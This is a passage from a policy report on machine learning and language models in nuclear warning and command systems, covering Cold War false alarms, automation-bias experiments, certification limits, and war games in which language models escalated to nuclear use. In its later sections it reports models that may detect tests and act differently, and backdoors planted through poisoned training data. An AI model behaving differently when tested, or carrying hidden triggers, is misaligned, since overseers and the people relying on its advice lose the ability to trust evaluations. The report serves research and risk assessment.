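NORAD then stopped using the attack format for line checks, added software to compare outgoing messages with the original data, and installed a screen showing what it was sending. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under the new rules, the officer first had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data in most cases. The command centres also kept telephone lines permanently open so that staff could quickly identify a false display.

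A program trained on normal traffic might have flagged these messages as anomalies, but ordinary error checks could do that more simply. Machine learning could also have done harm. Officers became suspicious partly because the raw numbers were absurd, and a language model that turned those numbers into a fluent paragraph about a growing Soviet attack might have hidden the best clue that the equipment was broken.

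### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Its designers were proud that computers assessed the data instead of people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker south of Moscow, had to decide what to tell his superiors.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he later said his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, and five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which should have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the sun, a satellite and an American missile field lined up near the autumn equinox, so sunlight reflecting off high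 clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

Chatham House suggests that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, this could have triggered a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to pass through the chain of command. A launch would not necessarily have followed, since only the top leadership could order one and other officers might have spotted the error. But those leaders would have had only minutes to decide, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

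Less is known about what the Soviet Union changed afterwards. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes satellites in two kinds of orbit, highly elliptical and geosynchronous. Satellites in different orbits view a missile field from different angles, so one reflection is unlikely to cause a false alarm from both.

Machine learning could have helped most in this case, because the error was in interpreting sensor data. A classifier trained on many similar reflections might have rejected this one. But the system was new, and the alignment occurred for only a short time each year, so the training data might have contained few or no examples. An engineer who understood the geometry could have written a rule for it.

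It would also be risky to program software to use Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm. A program that dismissed every warning of a small attack would miss a real one, such as an attack by a state with few missiles, or a few missiles aimed at a capital to kill the leadership. An enemy who learned the rule could keep its attack small enough to be dismissed.

### Human judgement, procedure and second sensors

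Brown called the "human safeguards" an integral part of the system and was confident they would catch every false alert. Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had corrected the equipment's failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for alarms that were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. Officers might have been more nervous if the same alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

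People were responsible for much of what went wrong. They tested software on a live warning system, designed a routine message that could turn into an attack warning if one component failed, and followed procedures that no longer made sense. On 3 June, when the command posts already believed that the data were false, a Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That conference prompted Pacific Command's flying command post to take off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

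In 1979 and 1980, the independent sensors probably mattered more than any individual's judgement. Officers had a second set of data that plainly contradicted the first, and most competent people would have noticed. The 1983 alarm is the best evidence for the value of human judgement, because Petrov had to doubt the computer before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. But he knew the system was unreliable, and an officer whose warning software had worked perfectly for ten years might not have doubted it. All three alarms are a reason to keep showing officers each sensor's separate report when software combines the data.

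These cases are limited evidence for the value of scepticism, because every warning of an attack so far has been false. An officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. Nobody knows how sceptical officers would respond to a real attack. The Department of Defense memo shows that Brown wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one.

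### A record of survivors

The absence of an accidental war is weak evidence that the safeguards were strong. American officers held four threat conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Two concerned real objects, a falling rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980, where better classification might have helped. The test scenario and the faulty chip caused the other two. With Petrov's alarm, that makes five serious cases. Even if each had a 45 per cent chance of leading to war, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding war in all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true risk was surely far lower, but five cases are too few to establish that. The record may also understate the risk, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

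The list of cases is incomplete too. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these errors before June 1980. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Documents about Colonel William Odom's experience of the October 1979 alarm came out only in 2022, in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs, and Blair later wrote that warning failures went on after 1980 without triggering alerts.

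Officials choose what to declassify, and they have an interest in releasing stories in which the safeguards worked. Even so, the American files are much fuller than the Soviet ones. Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave later. Podvig (2025) was still piecing together the Soviet side in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, four decades after Petrov's false alarm. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell how often their warning systems have failed.

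## Experiments: how people and language models behave in nuclear scenarios

Researchers can't rerun Petrov's false alarm with a better computer or a more trusting officer, so they invent a crisis, change one detail of it and see whether people respond differently. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has helped to run three experiments of this kind, one on nuclear threats and two on whether people accept a machine's advice. Other researchers have asked language models to lead a nuclear-armed state in a crisis, or to advise one.

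### A threat that a computer would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's idea that leaders can make a threat more believable by giving up control over it, using people who would receive the threat. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All of them read about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it.

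Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one form of this threat, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically once its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Each member of the public read one form, and each MP read both in random order.

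In the first public survey, automation added about 12 percentage points to the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. It also raised the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 11 to 20 per cent. The wording may have contributed to these effects, because respondents were told that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second survey. Automation still made the threat more believable, but no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it.

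The MPs responded differently, as the table shows.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat under human control | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

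MPs found the automated threat hardly more believable than the one under human control, and the small difference could easily be chance. Even so, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In their 2026 article on the same research, they write that automated threats were more credible, which is true of the public but not of the MPs.

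Most of the effect on MPs came from making the threat explicitly nuclear. Compared with the vague threat, the automated nuclear threat increased their opposition to crossing the line by 0.56 points, and the nuclear threat under human control increased it by 0.39 points, about 70 per cent as much. A leader trying to frighten a parliament could therefore get most of this effect without automation. The experiment may also have overstated how useful automation would be in practice, because respondents had confirmation that the system was on, which a real government would find hard to provide.

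But automating the threat seemed to provoke little additional foreign reaction. In the first public survey, an automated nuclear threat did not significantly increase fear of Russia or support for military spending compared with one under human control. The public thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation, but among MPs the difference was not significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith that a government would test such a system before using it. If Russian leaders shared this faith, the risk of an accident would deter them less from automating. This is speculation, since the experiment surveyed the targets of a threat and not anyone who might make one.

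### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Officials are much more likely to adopt software that only offers advice, which an officer can reject. The officer might accept bad advice too readily (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they saw ten more aircraft with some features hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI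 or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People with the least background in AI changed 20 per cent of their answers after advice from an AI. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern also holds in armed forces, rapid adoption could produce many officers who have used AI enough to trust it but not enough to recognise its mistakes. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that a person's trust rises and then falls with experience.

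Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, respondents correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has been extensively tested. In this experiment even the well-tested adviser was wrong half the time, but respondents could not have known this.

In a newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted the mistakes separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, a careful respondent could check the aircraft against a guide and see that the AI was wrong. The cadets still switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8 per cent of cases,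 compared with 18 per cent for the survey group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that military users may be less gullible than ordinary people. But the cadets made only 20 of these mistakes, so their error rate is uncertain. They were also much better at the task. When practising, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft, while the public identified 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

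Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent). For the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if testing makes it more reliable, but in this experiment the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one. Officers in a nuclear command post would presumably use only software that had passed an official test. A well-trained officer might then trust it more than an untrained one would, even if the test had missed something important.

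The study's figure for how often cadets and the public rejected correct advice, about 45 per cent of trials, is probably misleading. It would suggest that distrust of machines is a bigger problem than excessive trust, but the count seems to include every trial in which the cadet was already right, agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets' result covers 516 trials, about half of which should have contained correct advice, and the study counts 229 rejections. That is close to 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice, far too many for people who could usually identify the aircraft themselves.

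Real accidents provide better evidence that both errors matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes case studies of Army and Navy air defence. In 2003, the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, by contrast, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

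Making an automated aid more accurate does not remove the danger of automation bias and may increase it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The aircraft experiments tested whether respondents would follow bad advice, but not whether they would notice something the AI had failed to report. An officer would have to notice such an omission if a classifier silently discarded a real missile. The harder rounds also gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the results do not show how much time pressure alone affected their judgement.

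### Language models in charge of a superpower

An officer can use a language model to label an aircraft, and can also ask it what the enemy will do next or how to respond. Much of the research on such questions follows a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Jensen and colleagues describe it as a set of war games in which language models played invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

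In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more detailed game. One of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash) led each of two rival superpowers through crises such as a dispute over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time.

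Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising their alert level, in 95 per cent of the games. This figure does not measure how often nuclear weapons were used, which Payne reports separately as a percentage for each model. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so readers can convert those percentages back to whole numbers.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
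|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Thirty-two of the 42 sides reached tactical nuclear use. Each game had two sides, so nuclear use occurred in at least 16 of the 21 games (76 per cent).

All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, which were less violent but still extreme. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

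The models made more than 600 choices and never selected any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

The rules of the game probably explain part of this. Every game produced a winner, even if it ended in all-out nuclear war, so a model could do well by taking risks that would be reckless in reality. The instructions also gave the models roles to play, and described one leader as unpredictable, so it is less surprising that Gemini wrote about using its unpredictability as a tool. A real adviser would have different instructions and should not be rewarded for winning a nuclear war.

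People use nuclear weapons in games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, government officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. That rate is well below the one in Payne's game, but the two games had different rules, so the gap does not measure how much more aggressive the models are. Lamparth and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving models and national-security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses in this crisis game could be more aggressive than the experts', but the game had no nuclear options.

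If someone used one of these models as an adviser, the nuclear threats it readily recommends might not help to end a crisis. In Payne's game, the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. But these opponents were language models, and the British MPs were somewhat more inclined to back down when a threat became explicitly nuclear.

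### What a deadline did

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. If deadlines made no difference and each result were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

In one game about a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, it chose several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's win rate was zero in games without a deadline and 75 per cent in games with one. Claude reached about the same high level of escalation with or without a deadline, so a deadline's effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

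It is also hard to tell how much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior came from the deadline. Payne tied each deadline to a particular scenario, so games with a deadline also differed from the others in other ways, such as what each side stood to lose. Running the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would give the strongest evidence.

A deadline in the game is also quite different from the few minutes a president might have during a missile attack. It limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to compute an answer. The losing side could not retaliate after the game ended and nobody had to live with the result, so a losing model had nothing to lose by gambling on the last turn. A president who launches because time is running out would still face the other side's surviving submarines. The results do show that a model can appear restrained in a test without a deadline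 and behave aggressively in one with a deadline, so anyone testing a model for use in a crisis should run both kinds of test.

Deadlines also exposed the models' tendency to predict an opponent's moves from its past behaviour, which worked until the opponent changed. In one game with a deadline, Claude was winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat. Past behaviour would be a poor guide when a desperate enemy was about to do something new, which is when a commander would most need a prediction.

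### Asking the same question five times

Payne's games are detailed but few. Jensen and colleagues instead used many short scenarios in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which they published in August 2026. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

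In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

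This looks very different from Payne's results, and the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so even a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games. The actual figure, counting each side separately, was 76 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game, in which an opponent kept escalating and somebody had to win. A benchmark question ends after one answer, before the enemy responds. It therefore probably understates how far a model would go in a long crisis, while Payne's game probably overstates it.

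All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of escalation cases, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the options on each run and used a setting that allows some randomness in the model's choice of words. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better.

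Some of the disagreements were serious, however. In 24 per cent of escalation cases, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Prompts that produced both kinds of answer accounted for 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. An officer who asked DeepSeek once and was advised to threaten nuclear force could easily have received different advice by asking again.

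The models' choices also varied widely with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats might also predict them too readily when an American analyst asks what North Korea will do, which the benchmark did not test.

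The fixed menu could have distorted the results by leaving out answers a model would have preferred. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and more often in the other areas, usually to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Across all areas, 12 of the 40 alternatives differed from the model's usual answer. Eight of these were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. The menu therefore seems to have hidden some nuance without making the models' answers look much more aggressive than they were.

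### From the experiment to the command post

None of these experiments tested an actual nuclear command system. A model in a command post would have instructions, official documents and trained users that the models in these studies lacked, which could change its answers. The developers have since released newer models, which may be more restrained or more consistent, but researchers would need to repeat the tests to find out. The benchmark used only English, and Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what the same models would advise a Chinese or Russian staff officer. They also don't apply to the classifiers that might analyse missile warnings.

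This research still lacks an experiment that tests people and language models together. The aircraft studies measure how often people follow wrong advice on a simple task, while the benchmark measures what models recommend on a complicated one. Multiplying the two rates would not reliably estimate how often people would follow bad nuclear advice, because they may be much more careful about a nuclear launch than about a picture of an aircraft, and may also find it much harder to tell when the advice is wrong. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people working with models, and for experts to answer the same scenarios. A useful experiment would give serving officers a few minutes, a realistic warning and a model's recommendation, and compare their decisions with those of officers who had no model.

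Until somebody does this, the main reason for caution about a model's advice under time pressure is that the advice is unstable. An officer with five minutes would probably ask a question once and get a single fluent answer, with no sign that the model might have answered differently. Engineers could easily fix this by running the question many times at once and showing how the answers differed, which would take hardly any longer. Disagreement among the answers would be a good reason not to rely on them, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

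The wording of the question would still matter. When Jensen and colleagues added to the question that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, DeepSeek chose nuclear options about 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points. The other five models showed no significant change. A frightened officer might well add a sentence like that during a real alarm, so it would be safer to write and test the questions in advance.

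## Testing and certification: what can be shown before deployment

The West Point cadets followed an AI adviser more readily when the researchers described it as extensively tested. In a nuclear unit, that assurance would come from nuclear certification, the formal process for establishing that a component is safe and reliable enough for nuclear use. The published American rules suit software that engineers can read line by line and then leave unchanged, so they fit machine learning poorly. An alternative is to count a model's mistakes over a long trial, but this works badly for very rare events.

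### What nuclear certification demands

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last amended in March 2026, permits only certified items in nuclear operations. A programme manager first obtains design certification, which requires that the item work with the weapon, meet safety criteria, and have approved safety rules and technical manuals. The command that will use the item then trains a unit, screens its members for reliability, and has inspectors rate it ready.

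The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets further rules for software. A separate team checks the most sensitive code for sabotage as well as mistakes. This team must be independent of the developers in management, funding and technical methods, and the developers may not hire its former members for the same work for at least three years. The team examines the source code, which should be understandable even if another program generated it. It should then recompile the code and compare the result bit for bit with what the developers delivered. Only the certified version may enter service. The software must not be able to change its own instructions, and it must require two distinct human actions before it can launch or release a weapon.

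These rules suit a fixed, closed system because a verifier can work out what the program cannot do. If only one routine can produce the launch signal, and it runs only after two people have acted, the verifier doesn't have to wait years to see whether a missile launches by mistake. Under the manual, developers are even asked to test every possible combination of addresses for a routine that spreads wear across a memory chip. Testing every possible input would be impossible for a program that reads images, because a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

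It is unclear how much of the warning network such rules cover. The manual applies to software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, authorising or monitoring a weapon. Missile warning is not on that list, though secret rules may cover it. The manual also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, because a person later enters the target into the weapon system. That person is a weak safeguard if they only copy what a program recommended. The strictest public rules therefore apply close to the launch itself, where few people want machine learning anyway, and might not cover a model that helps to plan a bomber's mission.

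### Where a learned model fits badly

A classifier that stops learning before it enters service could meet several of these requirements, because it does not rewrite its own instructions and engineers can compare its files bit for bit. But engineers can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from the code that runs it, because that behaviour depends on what may be millions of fitted numbers. An auditor can confirm that nobody has altered these numbers, but cannot tell from reading them how the model will respond to an unfamiliar reflection.

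Updates are harder to accommodate. A model that kept learning in service would soon stop matching its certified version. If engineers instead retrained it once a year, they would have to certify a new version each year. The Air Force manual allows selective retesting when a change does not touch nuclear code, and it has an attachment on continuous delivery, which means releasing software in frequent small updates. Both work best when engineers can identify the part that changed, but retraining can change most of a model's parameters at once.

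The rest of the Pentagon is moving towards faster software releases. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Nuclear programmes may well keep their slower process, but they will increasingly exchange data with systems that are updated faster.

Those data can cause errors even when the model is certified. Suppose a supplier of commercial satellite images changes how it compresses them. The files still arrive in the approved format and pass the usual checks, but a classifier's scores may shift. The manual covers a similar problem in navigation. If a weapon system uses two independent navigation sources, the sources may not need their own safety analyses, but the software that combines them would probably need the strictest check. By the same reasoning, a program that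 combines satellite and radar warnings deserves more scrutiny than the software of either sensor.

### How long a clean record has to be

Verifiers who cannot interpret a model can still count its errors. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is higher, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies when *n* counts years of operation.

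| What engineers want to show | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one false alarm a year | 3 years |
| Fewer than one false alarm in ten years | 30 years |
| Fewer than one false alarm in a century | 300 years |
| Fewer than 1 missed launch in 100 | 300 launches |
| Fewer than 1 error in a million events | 3 million events |

A single false alarm during the trial would raise the 30 years to about 47.

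Engineers can save time by testing a model on old recordings. The current American warning satellites have been in service since 2011, so a complete archive would hold about 15 years of data. If a model produced no false alarms on the whole archive, that would show a false alarm rate below one every five years. But engineers also need data for training. If they used ten years of the archive for that, a clean result on the remaining five would show only that the rate was below 0.6 a year, or one false alarm every 20 months. Running ten copies of the model at once would not help, because they would all process the same satellite data.

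Retraining shortens the record further. If engineers replace a model every year, no version has a record longer than one year, which is only enough to show fewer than three false alarms a year. The records of earlier versions are some evidence about the new one if it is similar, but it is hard to say how much.

The trials must also resemble the conditions the model will encounter in use. A satellite might supply three million heat sources quite quickly, but nearly all would be ordinary. The alignment of sun, satellite and missile field that caused Petrov's false alarm occurred for only a short time each year, so a test that ran from May to July would have missed it.

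Nobody held the old systems to this standard. NORAD's computers produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980 and remained in use. But engineers could trace those alarms to test data and a suspect chip, then change the design. When a classifier gets a case wrong, engineers can retrain it on that case, but it may then get a different one wrong, and they will need a new trial to find out.

The "always" half of always/never is much easier to test. Hayes reports that Strategic Command already measures it. Crews can practise receiving orders as often as their commanders like, and 300 successes in a row would show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Commanders can therefore measure an improvement in positive control within months, while a loss of negative control might stay hidden for decades. This difference could easily bias them towards software that makes launch orders more reliable.

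### What simulation can add

Simulation helps engineers find faults by letting them create cases they would otherwise wait years to see. They can vary the number of missiles, their paths and the weather, or switch off a radar halfway through an attack. They can also recreate known causes of false alarms, such as the moonrise that triggered the Greenland radar in 1960, and test every new version of the system against them.

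Simulation is a poor way to prove that a model has no faults left, because simulated attacks reflect only what their designers expect. Suppose a model detects all of three million simulated attacks, which puts its miss rate on such attacks below one in a million. Suppose also a 5 per cent chance that a real attack would differ from the simulations in some way that made the model miss it half the time. The overall chance of a miss is then about 2.5 per cent, and running another three million simulations would barely change it.

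Recordings of real launches provide some test data, but none shows hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy jams the sensors. In such an attack, the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. Participants in a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop on AI and NC3 concluded that AI is riskiest under these conditions.

The people and networks around the model are even harder to simulate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. The paper calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

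### When an enemy can plan for the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures turn up by chance, but an enemy will look for an input that causes one. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, and that altered inputs can distort early-warning analysis once a model is in service. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a well-made backdoor. If the trigger is a particular sequence of 40 bits, a random input has about one chance in a trillion of matching it, so three million random trials would almost certainly miss it.

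The Air Force manual includes safeguards against sabotage. For example, developers should hide the nuclear purpose of their work from the seller when they buy the tools that translate their code. Training data is much harder to protect. American classifiers presumably learn partly from recordings of Russian and Chinese missile tests, so either country could corrupt the data by staging a few misleading launches, without hacking into anything.

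A red team, a group of friendly attackers, can look for altered inputs that fool a model, and any it finds are valuable. If it finds none, such inputs may still exist, and a more inventive enemy could find them.

Language models pose an additional problem because they may detect that they are being tested. Developers and outside researchers have found signs of this in some models. These findings do not prove that such a model would behave worse in real use. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results do not show how it would behave once deployed.

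Nuclear scenarios are especially easy to recognise as tests. Every report of a nuclear missile attack in a model's training data came from a drill, a false alarm or fiction, so receiving one is good evidence that the model is being tested. Evaluators could disguise some tests as routine work, such as summarising forty reports of which two contradict each other, but they can hardly disguise a test that simulates the start of a nuclear war.

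### How the pressures affect testing

Schedule pressure reduces the time for trials. The contractor for the next warning satellites already has testers working around the clock to limit delays, and a late programme is unlikely to add years of trial running. Even two years of trials without a false alarm would show only that the model produced fewer than 1.5 false alarms a year.

The demand for speed also means that engineers have to prove more before deployment. Participants in the workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure. An officer who has an hour can catch many of a model's mistakes, so the model need not be nearly perfect, but with only two minutes the officer has to rely mostly on earlier testing.

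Rivalry makes any delay look risky. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It gives them 120 days both to speed up purchasing and to submit standard methods for testing AI, so they could start buying models before they had agreed how to test them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That seems right about the memorandum's emphasis, although the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable.

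Ageing equipment is the best argument against waiting for proof. Suppose the old warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and a new model would produce one every ten years. If commanders insisted on 30 years of clean operation before switching, they would face about 30 false alarms from the old system instead of about three from the new one. They could reasonably accept a lower standard of three clean years, which is enough to show that the model has fewer than one false alarm a year. A model this good has about a 74 per cent chance of going three years without a false alarm.

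The argument works only if the new model detects attacks at least as well as the old equipment, and if those are the only two options. Commanders could also replace the old computers with new ones that run rules people can read. They could then run the model alongside, without showing its output to the officers on duty, to build a longer track record while nobody depends on it.

### Whether official guidance exists

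The February 2025 workshop had 30 participants from government, universities and research groups. They knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be used in NC3, or for comparing it with other ways of getting the same benefit. They also thought much of the network was too old to run AI immediately, which gave officials some time to write rules.

The United States had some rules. The Air Force's software manual applies to weapons software whether a person or a program wrote the code. Under Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which Hays quotes, AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities, but the section set no technical test.

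The June 2026 memorandum cancelled the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex by early September, and the test methods by early October. It also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which lacks specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

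The workshop's finding therefore probably still holds for public guidance. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in September 2026 that governments had a limited understanding of the risks of AI in the nuclear enterprise and lacked frameworks to manage them. Classified guidance may exist, but outsiders could not judge its quality.

### Proposed remedies

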